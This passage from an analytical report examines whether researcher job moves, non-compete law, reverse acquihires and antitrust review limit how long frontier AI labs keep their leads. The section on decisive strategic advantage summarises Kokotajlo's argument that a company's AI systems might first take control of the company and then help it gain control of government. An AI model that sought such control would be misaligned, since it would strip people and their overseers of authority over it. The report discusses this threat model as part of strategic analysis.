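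The gap narrowed with time, probably because workers who disliked the buyer left early. Over three years, acquired workers were only about 15% more likely than ordinary hires to leave. The best-paid quarter of acquired workers were especially likely to leave, but this didn't show until two years after the purchase. Kim suspects that they were waiting for shares to vest. A lab might still have all its best acquired researchers after 12 months and lose them the following year.

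Some buyers keep more of the staff they acquire than others. The published version of the study, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (Kim, 2024), found a smaller gap where the founders stayed together, where workers had been at the start-up longer, and where the buyer kept the start-up as a separate unit. Google did the last of these with DeepMind, which it bought in 2014 and ran as a distinct London lab for years. David Silver, for one, stayed for more than a decade after the sale.

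Experience with acquisitions also helps buyers keep staff. Kim found in an earlier paper that each previous start-up purchase reduced the extra departures caused by a mismatch by 0.9 percentage points, and companies such as Google have bought dozens of start-ups. Bauhaus-Universität Weimar's *Neue Publikation in Small Business Economics* describes a study of 454 founders who joined Google and Meta through 241 purchases. The study suggests that founders are harder to keep individually than as a whole team.

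These results apply better to the purchase of a small AI start-up than to a merger of frontier labs. In Kim's data, which exclude founders and the earliest employees, the average start-up brought the buyer about 60 workers. A frontier lab has thousands of staff, and its researchers get more outside offers than most of the people in these records did.

People who leave may also start companies instead of joining a competitor. Kim (2020), in *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship*, found that an acquisition substantially raised the rate at which acquired staff founded their own companies, perhaps because the new owner wasn't interested in their ideas.

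### Whom a buyer can bind in California

Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code bans non-competes, but section 16601 makes an exception for the sale of a business. In the text published by FindLaw, an owner who sells all of their interest in a business, or anyone who sells its goodwill (the value of its reputation and customer relationships), can promise the buyer not to run a similar one. The promise can cover only places where the business operated, and it lasts only while the buyer carries on a similar business there. Without the exception, a founder could sell a company and immediately open an identical one.

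The exception clearly covers a founder who sells a large stake, but probably not most employees, even at a company that pays them in shares. In *Samuelian v. Life Generations Healthcare, LLC* (2024), the California Court of Appeal explained that the seller must own a "substantial interest" and that the price must include some goodwill. The judges thought a non-compete tied to the sale of a 1% stake would probably fail, and cited an earlier case in which a 7% stake had been too small.

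That earlier case, the California Court of Appeal's *Hill Medical Corp. v. Wycoff* (2001), concerned a company that bought back a departing man's shares and tried to hold him to a non-compete in the buy-back agreement. In *Bosley Medical Group v. Abramson* (1984), judges called a doctor's stock purchase agreement "a sham" meant to get around the ban. An AI lab therefore can't hold its researchers to non-competes by giving each of them a few shares and buying the shares back when they resign.

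Freshfields' *Non Competes in California* (2025) advises that an option to buy shares doesn't count as ownership until the employee uses it, and that the longest non-compete a California court would accept is about three or four years from the closing of the sale. A judge won't shorten or narrow a clause that goes too far, so a buyer that asks for too much can't enforce the clause at all.

The non-compete period also has to run from the sale, not from the day the seller stops working for the buyer. Epstein Becker Green's *When the Deal Closes, the Trade Secrets Don't* reports that in March 2026 a federal judge in San Diego refused to enforce a non-compete against a former half-owner of a company because it took effect when his employment ended. A separate non-compete in the seller's employment contract doesn't help the buyer either. LexBlog describes *Fillpoint v. Maas*, in which the court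 held such a term void even though the employee had also sold shares in the same transaction.

The table applies these rules to people at an imaginary California start-up.

| Person | What happens in the deal | Can the new employer enforce a non-compete? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Founder with 20% | Sells all the shares to the buyer | Probably, if the time and area are limited |
| Founder with 20% | Sells half and remains an owner | Perhaps, if a judge finds it reasonable |
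| Engineer with 0.3% | Sells all the shares to the buyer | Almost certainly not |
| Engineer with unused options | Receives cash for them | No |
| Founder with 20% | Takes a job at a company that licenses the technology but buys no shares | Apparently not |

The second row reflects *Samuelian*, a case about two brothers who had sold about half their stake in a nursing-home company. The court reasoned that part-owners who still see private information and vote on important decisions are more like current employees than former ones. It didn't decide whether the brothers' non-compete was reasonable.

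One percent of a lab worth $300 billion is $3 billion, and few people besides founders own that much. If two frontier labs merged, section 16601 would therefore let the buyer enforce non-competes against some of the founders and hardly anyone who trains the models. Freshfields, by contrast, expects that the people a buyer most wants will nearly always own more than 1%, which may be true of a ten-person start-up.

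The last row of the table is based on the wording of the statute, not on a decided case. *The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026) explains that a license-and-hire deal usually transfers no shares. Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI was an exception. If the founder sells nothing to the new employer, there is no sale for the non-compete to protect. *Non-Competes in Acqui-Hire Deals* (Springmeyer), a lawyer's note for start-ups, gives this as a reason for a California company to buy the business instead of only hiring its staff.

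A founder might still give up all of their shares during a license-and-hire deal, for example if the start-up used the licence fee to buy them back. But then the start-up would be the buyer, and it is unclear whether the large company could rely on the exception.

### What Google and Microsoft got for their money

Noam Shazeer joined Google in 2000 and left in 2021 to co-found Character.AI. In August 2024 Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology and brought back Shazeer and several colleagues. Hutchinson cites a Wall Street Journal report in which people who worked on AI at Google said they didn't know what the company would do with the technology. Google therefore seems to have paid mainly for Shazeer and his colleagues.

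Shazeer became a co-leader of Google's Gemini models. In June 2026, about 22 months after the deal, he announced that he was moving to OpenAI. Altman replied that Shazeer was one of the people he had most wanted to work with since OpenAI began (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*). OpenAI put him in charge of research on model architecture, which is close to the work that made him famous.

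Shazeer gave no reason for leaving. *AI传奇诺姆·沙泽尔离开谷歌加入OpenAI，曾为Transformer作者和Gemini负责人* (2026), published by the Chinese business site Huxiu, suggests that he had grown tired of Google's slow approvals. In 2021 he could not get permission to release a chatbot, and after his return new conversational products still needed months of review by several departments. If that is right, Google paid to bring back someone who had left over its bureaucracy, then lost him for the same reason. Kim's theory doesn't quite cover this case, because Shazeer chose to return and already knew what Google was like.

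If Google had bought Character.AI outright, Shazeer, as a selling founder, might have signed a three-year non-compete. It would have run until August 2027, and OpenAI would have had to wait another 14 months to hire him. But competition agencies might have delayed or blocked the purchase.

Google got some value for its money, since Gemini caught up with ChatGPT on several tests while Shazeer helped to lead it. The $2.7 billion also paid for other staff and for settling with Character.AI's investors. The deal shows that a licence fee can secure a researcher for two years without keeping them for the long term.

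In a March 2024 deal with Inflection AI, Microsoft hired the two founders and most of the staff, leaving just two employees, according to *Reverse Acquihires in AI* (Haekens, 2026). Microsoft paid $620 million for a licence and another $30 million for Inflection to give up any legal claims over the hiring. Inflection's chief operating officer still described it as "a wholly independent company". It is unclear how many of those hired are still at Microsoft.

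Other deals have split teams. American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* reports that Amazon hired Adept AI's founders and about two-thirds of its staff in June 2024, and that the rest carried on under new managers. In 2025 Google paid $2.4 billion to license technology from the coding start-up Windsurf and hire its chief executive and main researchers. Another company later took over the rest of the business, according to Heavybit (2026).

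If the earlier evidence about teams applies here, a split like Windsurf's destroys some value. It also leaves know-how outside the large company. According to Founder Collective's *The Rise of Reverse Acquihires*, the employees who stayed at Character.AI received cash and shares and now control the business. They are as free as anyone else in California to join a frontier lab.

### xAI after it joined SpaceX

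On 2 February 2026 Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in exchange for shares, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. The Next Web (2026) reported that Tony Wu, a co-founder central to xAI's operations, announced his departure on 10 February and that Jimmy Ba resigned within a day. By its account, only two of the 11 people who had founded xAI with Musk remained by mid-March, and both had left by 28 March.

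Founders began leaving xAI well before SpaceX bought it, so the merger can't explain all the departures. Christian Szegedy left in February 2025, a year before the purchase. By 11 February 2026, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026), half the founding team had gone, along with xAI's general counsel, chief financial officer and head of product engineering.

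Musk ran both companies, so the merger also didn't give the founders a new boss, as it would have in most of Kim's cases. Ba reportedly left amid tension over demands for better models. In March Musk said that xAI "wasn't built right" the first time and that he was rebuilding it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*), so some of the founders may not have been welcome to stay. The prospect of a public listing for SpaceX, normally a reason to stay, didn't keep them.

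xAI stayed competitive after losing all of Musk's co-founders. In August 2026, five months after the last one left, Artificial Analysis ranked it level with Meta in third place among American labs. The co-founders' knowledge may already have spread to colleagues, or xAI's chips may have mattered more than its co-founders. Either explanation weakens the idea that a buyer loses its advantage when the most famous people leave.

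### How competition agencies have treated these deals

In the United States, companies must notify the government of large purchases of shares or assets and wait before completing them. Cornerstone Research's *Acquihires and Labor Markets* explains that a license-and-hire deal usually involves neither, so it generally needs no filing. Hutchinson thinks these deals appeal to companies partly because they close faster without a waiting period and carry no risk of a large fee if an agency blocks the deal.

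A buyer that acquires the start-up can hold the selling founders to a non-compete, but it may face months of review. If it instead hires the founders and licenses their technology, it gets them immediately, but in California it can't use a contract to stop them from leaving for a rival. Large AI companies have mostly chosen to hire and license, which makes sense if they expect a researcher's knowledge to lose much of its value within two or three years.

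In 2024 the FTC opened an investigation into whether Microsoft and Inflection had designed their deal to avoid review, and it also looked into Amazon's deal with Adept. Hutchinson reports that both inquiries appear to have stalled since the change of administration. Consilium Law says the Department of Justice had begun a formal investigation of Google's deal with Character.AI by mid-2025.

Britain's CMA decided that hiring nearly all of Inflection's staff and licensing its technology amounted to acquiring an "enterprise", which brought the deal under UK merger law. It then cleared the deal because it didn't expect competition to suffer, according to an article reposted by Zigzag Digital Associates (2026). So a British regulator can treat a group of people as a business, even if the company that employed them still exists.

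The deals have since grown. On Christmas Eve 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to a $20 billion deal to license technology from Groq, a start-up that designs AI chips, and hire its top staff. Shannon (2026), in *Reverse Acqui-Hires and the Quiet Consolidation of Big Tech*, called what remained of Groq "a legally independent husk". Nvidia maintains it didn't acquire the company. Weeks later the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was beginning to examine such deals to see whether companies were using them to avoid merger review.

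Two economic models suggest what the agencies should worry about. Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke (2024), in *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power*, show that a company may buy a start-up to remove the main competitor for specialised staff. Those staff then have fewer places to go, so the buyer can pay them less. *Startup Acquisitions* (2023) models a company that takes on staff to keep them from a rival that could have used them better. With a patent, the two companies could agree on a licence that benefited both, but a company doesn't own its workers, so it can only try to stop them leaving.

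Both models expose a weakness in the claim that job moves limit consolidation. A researcher who dislikes a merger needs somewhere else to work, and each merger leaves fewer places to go, so the freedom to leave becomes less useful against the next one. If two of five frontier labs merge, their researchers have three alternatives. After two more mergers there is only one, and it may not be hiring.

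### November 2023 at OpenAI

Researchers who are free to leave can undo a merger, but they can also create something like one by moving to another company together. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Within three days Microsoft said it would hire him and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to run a new AI research group. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. The signers said Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. Altman returned as chief executive within days, with a mostly new board.

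Before the crisis began, Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to much of its technology, so in effect only the hiring was missing from a license-and-hire deal. Four months after the crisis, Microsoft arranged both a licence and hiring with Inflection.

California's ban on non-competes made the threat credible, but nobody knows how many employees would have moved. Signing the letter carried little risk, especially once most colleagues had signed, and many signers probably wanted Altman back more than they wanted to work for Microsoft. They would also have had to give up their OpenAI shares unless Microsoft agreed to replace them. Some might have gone to Anthropic or Google instead. A whole team can move to one employer only if that employer can take everyone at once, and in 2023 very few companies had the money and chips to do so. The largest companies are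 therefore the most likely to gain from a mass resignation.

### A promise the staff haven't made

To keep a merge-and-assist promise like the one in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a lab can cancel its next training run, lend its chips, and hand over its code and model parameters, but it can't hand over its researchers because it doesn't own them.

California law gives labs more room to restrict each other than to restrict their former researchers. In *Ixchel v. Biogen*, a 2020 case about two drug companies, the state Supreme Court held that judges should uphold a contract limiting competition between businesses if the limit is reasonable. The same restriction on a former employee is void even if it is reasonable. A properly drafted contract between two labs might therefore stop one from competing with the other, while leaving everyone who works there free to join a third lab. Even the founders couldn't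 be bound under section 16601 unless the deal included a sale of the company.

Kim's findings give some idea of who would leave. Like the workers in that study, most researchers at the assisting lab wouldn't have chosen the organisation they now had to help. But the Charter requires the other project to be "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", so people who had joined for those reasons might find it a better match than a typical corporate buyer. Researchers who cared more about winning, or who didn't trust the other lab, would be the most likely to leave.

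The problem could get worse if a lab's value fell sharply after it announced that it would stop competing and help another lab, because staff with unvested shares would then lose little by resigning. The lab receiving help could offer them its own shares, but this would be very expensive if the assisting lab had thousands of employees.

Helping also spreads the leader's secrets to more people. If each lab has 1,000 researchers and 10% of the leader's leave every year, 100 people a year could take its methods elsewhere. If the assisting lab's researchers learn those methods and 34% of them leave in the first year, as in Kim's data, another 340 people could do the same. The number of possible leaks would rise more than fourfold just when the leader most wants to keep its methods from a reckless competitor.

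Keeping the two labs separate should reduce departures, if Kim's later results apply. The assisting lab's teams could stay together under their own managers and work on defined tasks, such as testing the leader's models for dangerous behaviour. They wouldn't need to know how the leader trains its models, so anyone who left would take less knowledge with them. But the leader would get less help with training, which is what many of those researchers do best.

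## How long do leads last, and how much do job moves shorten them?

A lead among the top AI labs now lasts weeks. The best models that anyone can download are roughly three to ten months behind the best commercial ones, depending on the test. Job moves probably shorten both kinds of lead, but nobody has measured by how much, because rivals have several other ways to catch up.

### Weeks at the top

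The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 has had the next longest lead, a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

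A model's time at the top can be shorter than its lab's lead, because a lab that replaces its own leading model with a better one is still ahead. A single fast rival can also end a model's time at the top, so a lab in fourth place may be much more than seven weeks behind.

The order changed even faster in autumn 2026. When Artificial Analysis launched its rebuilt index on 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points. A day later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By 17 November, Anthropic led again with Claude Fable 5.2, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in second and Gemini 4 Carbon in third (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

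When three labs are this close, the choice of test can also change which one is ahead. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance.

Google's position looked much worse that summer, after Noam Shazeer and John Jumper left. But Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported on 30 September that Google was back among the top three labs, with a model that scored 23 points higher than its last one outside the smaller Flash series. A lab can evidently close a gap while some of its top researchers are leaving. But Shazeer helped lead Gemini until June and may well have shaped the new model, so this doesn't show that those researchers were unimportant.

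### Months behind the frontier

The gap between closed models and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, is longer and better studied. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) matches each open model with the first closed model to score at least as high, and measures the lag as the time between the two. Epoch AI made a similar comparison for each day from January to late May 2026, but counted an open model as caught up if the closed model was not significantly better.

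Other estimates use different evidence. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests, eight of them private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the evaluation group METR's data on how long a task AI models can complete.

| Source | What was compared | Lag behind closed models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
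| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the best American one, on the same day | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of task completed | About 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, from a newsletter that follows these models closely, gives a wider range of 6 to 18 months.

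Estimates differ partly because they use different definitions of catching up. Epoch AI's average rises from four months to six if the open model has to score higher than the closed one. Raschka's method can make a follower look closer than it is, because it measures the lag from the release of a closed model that may have scored much higher. By this method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, which matches the time since GPT-4o's release. In a comparison by the research firm SemiAnalysis, no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 that December, about seven months after GPT-4o's release.

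Open-weight models tend to trail by more on private tests. When Artificial Analysis moved most of its index to private questions or answers, the best open-weight model went from three points behind the leader to 12. Epoch AI notes the same pattern, which plausibly arises because developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily towards public tests. The longer estimates of the lead are therefore probably more accurate for the hardest work.

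These figures cover only models that outsiders can test. Raschka and Epoch AI both warn that the leading labs may have better models they haven't released. Suppose Anthropic finished a model four months before selling it, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched that model, as soon as it was ready. The real gap would then be about seven months, not the three months visible to the public. The public figure would be right if both companies had waited equally long, but outsiders don't know how long either one waited.

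### Six ways to close a gap

Hiring is one of several ways a follower can catch up, and the leader can slow only some of the others.

| Route | What the follower gains | How the leader can slow it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring the leader's staff | Judgement, ideas and warnings about what failed | Pay people to stay, or use non-competes outside California |
| Reading publications | A written account of a method | Publish less, or later |
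| Seeing that something works | A reason to spend money on the same approach | Keep the model secret |
| Independent discovery | The same method, found without help | It can't |
| Copying from a model's outputs | Examples of good answers to train on | Hide the model's reasoning, or block suspicious accounts |
| Getting more compute | More experiments and larger models | Buy the chips first |

Copying from outputs, usually called distillation, means asking the leader's model a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. The follower gets much of the behaviour without learning how the leader produced it. Distillation is a good way to catch up, but it does little to help a follower get ahead, because the leader's model has to exist before anyone can copy it.

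Labs can learn from a competitor just by seeing that something works, which is easy to overlook. A lab with ten promising ideas and enough chips to test two of them at full scale will probably choose wrongly most of the time. If a competitor then releases a model that could only have come from one of the other eight, the lab knows which idea to test next, even if the competitor explains nothing.

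A lab that kept all its researchers would therefore still face the other five routes. But it may have some advantages that no route can carry to a rival. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. An engineer who leaves can explain how such a system works but can't bring the users along.

### How reasoning models spread

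The best-documented example of a lead closing began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with six for models that don't reason at length.

OpenAI hid the models' full reasoning from users and published few details of the training. But it did reveal that it had used reinforcement learning and that the models improved when they had more time to think, which was already a valuable hint for a rival.

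The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. Raschka puts it 130 days behind, which exactly matches the time since the release of o1-preview and o1-mini. Anthropic followed with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February. In March, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced o1 at the top of Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI regained the lead with o3 in April. Some of these companies had shown earlier previews, so they had reproduced the basic idea even sooner.

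Meta's bidding for OpenAI's staff began in June 2025, after all these releases, so it can't explain any of this. Quieter moves between American labs may have helped Anthropic and Google. For DeepSeek, the other routes are a more convincing explanation. It had published the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind R1 in a paper on mathematics in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, so it had developed much of the approach independently. OpenAI's release then showed that the approach was worth a large investment.

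Distillation may have contributed too. Soon after R1 came out, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had copied from its models' outputs. But DeepSeek couldn't see the models' hidden reasoning, which would have been the most useful part to copy.

DeepSeek then published R1's parameters and a description of its training. Other labs could now learn the basic recipe by reading, without hiring anyone from OpenAI or experimenting much. OpenAI had kept the recipe secret for perhaps a year, and it became public four months after the release of the first product that relied on it.

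Meta is the odd case because it hired several people who had worked on o1, yet released Muse Spark, the reasoning model described earlier, about 19 months after o1-preview. By then the basic method had been public for more than a year. If the hires made a difference, it was probably by helping Meta carry out that method well, which would fit the earlier evidence on tacit knowledge.

### Catching up without the leader's staff

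Chinese labs offer a rough test of whether a follower needs to hire from the leader. Kahn and Goldman point out that companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have built competitive models even though they don't recruit from the same pool as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Every model that led Epoch's index in that period was American. More recently, the gap has looked smaller. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, by Raschka's count, when Moonshot released its parameters in November 2026. In October it had the highest score of any model on a test of command-line work, one of nine tests in Artificial Analysis' new index.

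So a lab can stay within several months of the leader without hiring from it. The Chinese labs didn't make up for the missing hires with more computing power. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored about two points lower on Epoch AI's index. Much of its performance must have come from something other than chips, such as published research, distillation or the company's own ideas.

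Hiring could still matter for reaching first place. The labs that have traded the lead since 2023 all recruit from one another, and the Chinese labs, which mostly don't recruit from them, had not taken the lead by December 2026. But the Chinese labs also have far smaller budgets, as Interconnects notes, so their limited access to American labs' staff can explain only part of their seven-month lag.

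The separation isn't complete, either. Some researchers at Chinese labs studied or worked in the United States, and they meet American colleagues at conferences. As with the TEA laser, a conversation can pass on know-how without anyone changing jobs.

Amazon, by contrast, can hire from any lab in San Francisco and has more money than Moonshot. Yet Amazon Ergo was 175 days behind the closed frontier when it came out on 1 December 2026, nearly three times Kimi's lag at release. Amazon may have put less effort into the project, or held the model back for longer before releasing it. Still, being free to hire the leader's researchers doesn't guarantee that a lab will catch up quickly.

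### How much of the catching up comes from job moves?

A simple model illustrates what would have to be true for job moves to shorten a lead a lot. Its numbers are invented, so its results are not estimates.

Suppose a follower makes one unit of progress a year through its own work and the leader makes *s* units. Leaks of all kinds, including job moves, close a share *d* of the gap *G* each year. The leader's extra speed widens the gap by *s* − 1 units a year, and leaks narrow it by *d* × *G*. The gap stops changing when these are equal:

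G = (s − 1) / d

From then on, leaks help the follower match the leader's pace of *s* units a year, so it stays G/s years behind. If *s* is 1.5 and *d* is 0.5, the gap settles at one unit and the lag at two-thirds of a year, or eight months. This is the same calculation as in the earlier two-lab example, except that secrets last two years on average instead of one.

Leaks limit the lead in this model because the follower has more to copy when the gap is bigger. If the leader were two units ahead, the follower would gain a full unit a year from leaks. The leader's own research outpaces the follower's by only half a unit a year, so the gap would shrink. Once the gap is down to one unit, the follower gains exactly half a unit a year from leaks, and the gap stops shrinking. To close it entirely, the follower would have to do its own research as fast as the leader.

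If job moves account for some of the leaks, stopping all job moves would lengthen the lag from eight months to the figures in the table.

| Share of leaks due to job moves | Lag without job moves | Time that job moves had saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | About 9 months | About 1 month |
| 25% | About 11 months | About 3 months |
| 50% | 16 months | 8 months |
| 80% | 40 months | 32 months |

Nobody knows which row is most accurate. Banning non-competes does little to stop a lab from locking in its lead if job moves account for a tenth of what leaks, but the ban may be one of the most important limits on the industry's concentration if they account for four-fifths. The spread of reasoning models and the progress of the Chinese labs are evidence against the bottom row, at least for basic methods, but they are weaker evidence about the know-how that separates the best model from the fourth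 best.

The measured lags can't settle the question, because many combinations of speed and leakage (*d*) produce the same lag, and outsiders can't observe either one. A follower would be four months behind if the leader were 50% faster and *d* were 1, but also if the leader were 10% faster and *d* were about 0.27.

Dividing *d* among the routes is harder still, because they work together. An engineer who joins a rival has usually read the same papers and seen the same products as the new colleagues, and the engineer's advice may help them get a published method to work. Closing one route would also lead followers to use the others more. A lab that couldn't hire from the leader would probably put more effort into studying the outputs of the leader's models, so the table may overstate the damage from stopping job moves.

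The best evidence would come from a change that affected only job moves. Washington's ban on non-competes, which starts in June 2027, is close to that. But it will mainly affect Microsoft and Amazon, and two companies are too few to separate the ban's effect from everything else that happens to them that year.

The model also assumes that one lab is always faster. That fits the gap between closed and open-weight models fairly well. Epoch AI measured an average lag of three months from 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early 2026, so the gap has been roughly stable, as expected if leaks offset the closed labs' greater speed. The assumption doesn't fit Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which overtook one another within weeks in autumn 2025. Leaks alone can't put a follower ahead, so each of these labs must sometimes be faster, or at least release its work sooner.

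### Can a lead of a few months be decisive?

Even if job moves shorten leads, the leads that remain might be long enough to matter. Kokotajlo argued in a 2019 essay, discussed in the first section, that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) through steady progress. He restated the argument in 2021 in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

In the restated argument, Kokotajlo thinks it plausible that a technological lead of 30 years was enough to dominate the world during and after the Industrial Revolution. He assumes a pace 10 to 100 times faster for AI, so a lead of 0.3 to three years might be enough. Leads that long are fairly common today, and a leading project might keep one for a few years. On these assumptions, even if job moves cut a lead from 16 months to eight, it might still be long enough to dominate the world.

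But Kokotajlo then wrote that his "original argument was wrong", because he had confused two measures of a lead, the number of ideas the leader has that its rival lacks and the time the rival needs to reach the leader's present position. If everyone starts having ideas ten times faster, a rival that is 100 ideas behind needs only a tenth as long to reach that position.

He compared two projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. If each project relies only on its own ideas, the distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The leader gains a little distance, but its lead in seconds becomes much shorter.

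Epoch AI found an average gap of eight points between closed and open-weight models in early 2026. That gap equals 16 months of progress at the pace of models that don't reason at length, but only about seven months at the pace since the first reasoning models.

Kokotajlo concluded that leads shorten automatically as progress speeds up, provided the leader produces only a small part of that progress. But he still thought that if a single company did 30% of the important research at the start of a period of rapid progress lasting several years, that would probably be enough for a decisive advantage. A lab might reach 30% by buying two competitors, even if none of the three could have done so alone, and its lead would then depend less on public research.

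Paul Christiano accepted that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight the American government if it could gain control of it, for example by lobbying with the help of advanced AI. He usually imagined that the company's own AI systems would have taken control of the company first.

A reader raised a more basic objection, asking whether dominance depends on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". In the first section's example of two labs, making both ten times faster left the runner-up no further behind in time but ten times further behind in capability. That speedup makes the lead ten times as dangerous if power depends on how much more the leader can do, but no more dangerous if it depends on time.

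Another reader returned to Kokotajlo's original point that leaks won't speed up as much as research. Kokotajlo still thought this would help the leader, but wasn't sure it would outweigh the automatic shortening of leads. Job moves won't speed up as much either, because an engineer still has to decide to leave, agree terms with a new employer and learn how its systems work. If that takes three months, a leader working at ten times today's pace would meanwhile make as much progress as it now makes in two and a half years.

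## Would the check still work once AI does most of the research?

Job moves would probably do less to limit a lead once AI does most of the research, because AI systems can't resign and take a lab's knowledge to a competitor. That may be some way off. People still decide what the leading labs work on, and the labs pay more than ever for the few who do this well.

### What stays behind when AI does the work

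The engineer described earlier knows when to abandon a failing training run. If an AI agent makes that decision instead, the judgement lies in the model's trained parameters, and the agent records its reasons in a log that later agents can read. Both stay on the company's computers, and the staff may know only that the run recovered.

If AI did most of the research, fewer people would understand any given method. Suppose each researcher has a 10% chance of leaving a lab in a given year. If 100 of them understand a method, at least one is almost certain to leave. If only five understand it, the chance falls to 41%, and whoever leaves might not join a rival.

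Chips also matter more, because a lab with more of them can run more agents. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research division worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI最新内部数据公开！2028年实现全自动AI研究* (2026), a Chinese account of figures OpenAI published. Until June, the agents worked fewer hours than the people. The median researcher used about $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

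An hour of an agent's work isn't necessarily worth an hour of a skilled person's. But when a researcher resigns, OpenAI keeps the agents, and the next employer has to supply its own. At $7,000 a day for 250 working days, one heavy user's agents would cost $1.75 million a year. A large company could easily afford that, but a start-up with 50 such researchers would need almost $90 million a year.

A thief could still copy parameters and logs. A stolen copy would contain far more than any employee could remember, so automation might replace many small leaks with a few very large ones.

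### How far automation has gone

Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models rated who led each task, so the estimate depends on how accurate those ratings are. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out that the highest level of automation on Anthropic's chart was still at 0%.

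A lab can automate a lot of work without making faster progress, so evidence from the evaluation group METR is more useful. Its staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data, including test results for unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

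METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI's help accounts for about 80% of it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate is uncertain. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions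 to the most important parts of model training without human help.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it was withholding confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving and details of what might slow it down.

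If Anthropic is right about the value of this material, some of its most useful knowledge is short enough to fit in a report, and an employee who knows it could take it to a rival. But a company preparing to go public has other reasons to keep such figures private, so the redactions are only weak evidence of how much the figures would help a competitor.

METR's staff now know some of this too. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access similar to its own risk-assessment teams'. These evaluators will presumably have to keep what they learn confidential, as employees do, but rivals will have more people with inside knowledge of Anthropic to recruit.

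### How much of the speed belongs to the researcher?

A modest rise in a lab's overall pace can depend on a very large rise in what each researcher gets done. Better models come from both better methods and more training compute. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if compute keeps growing at its usual rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.

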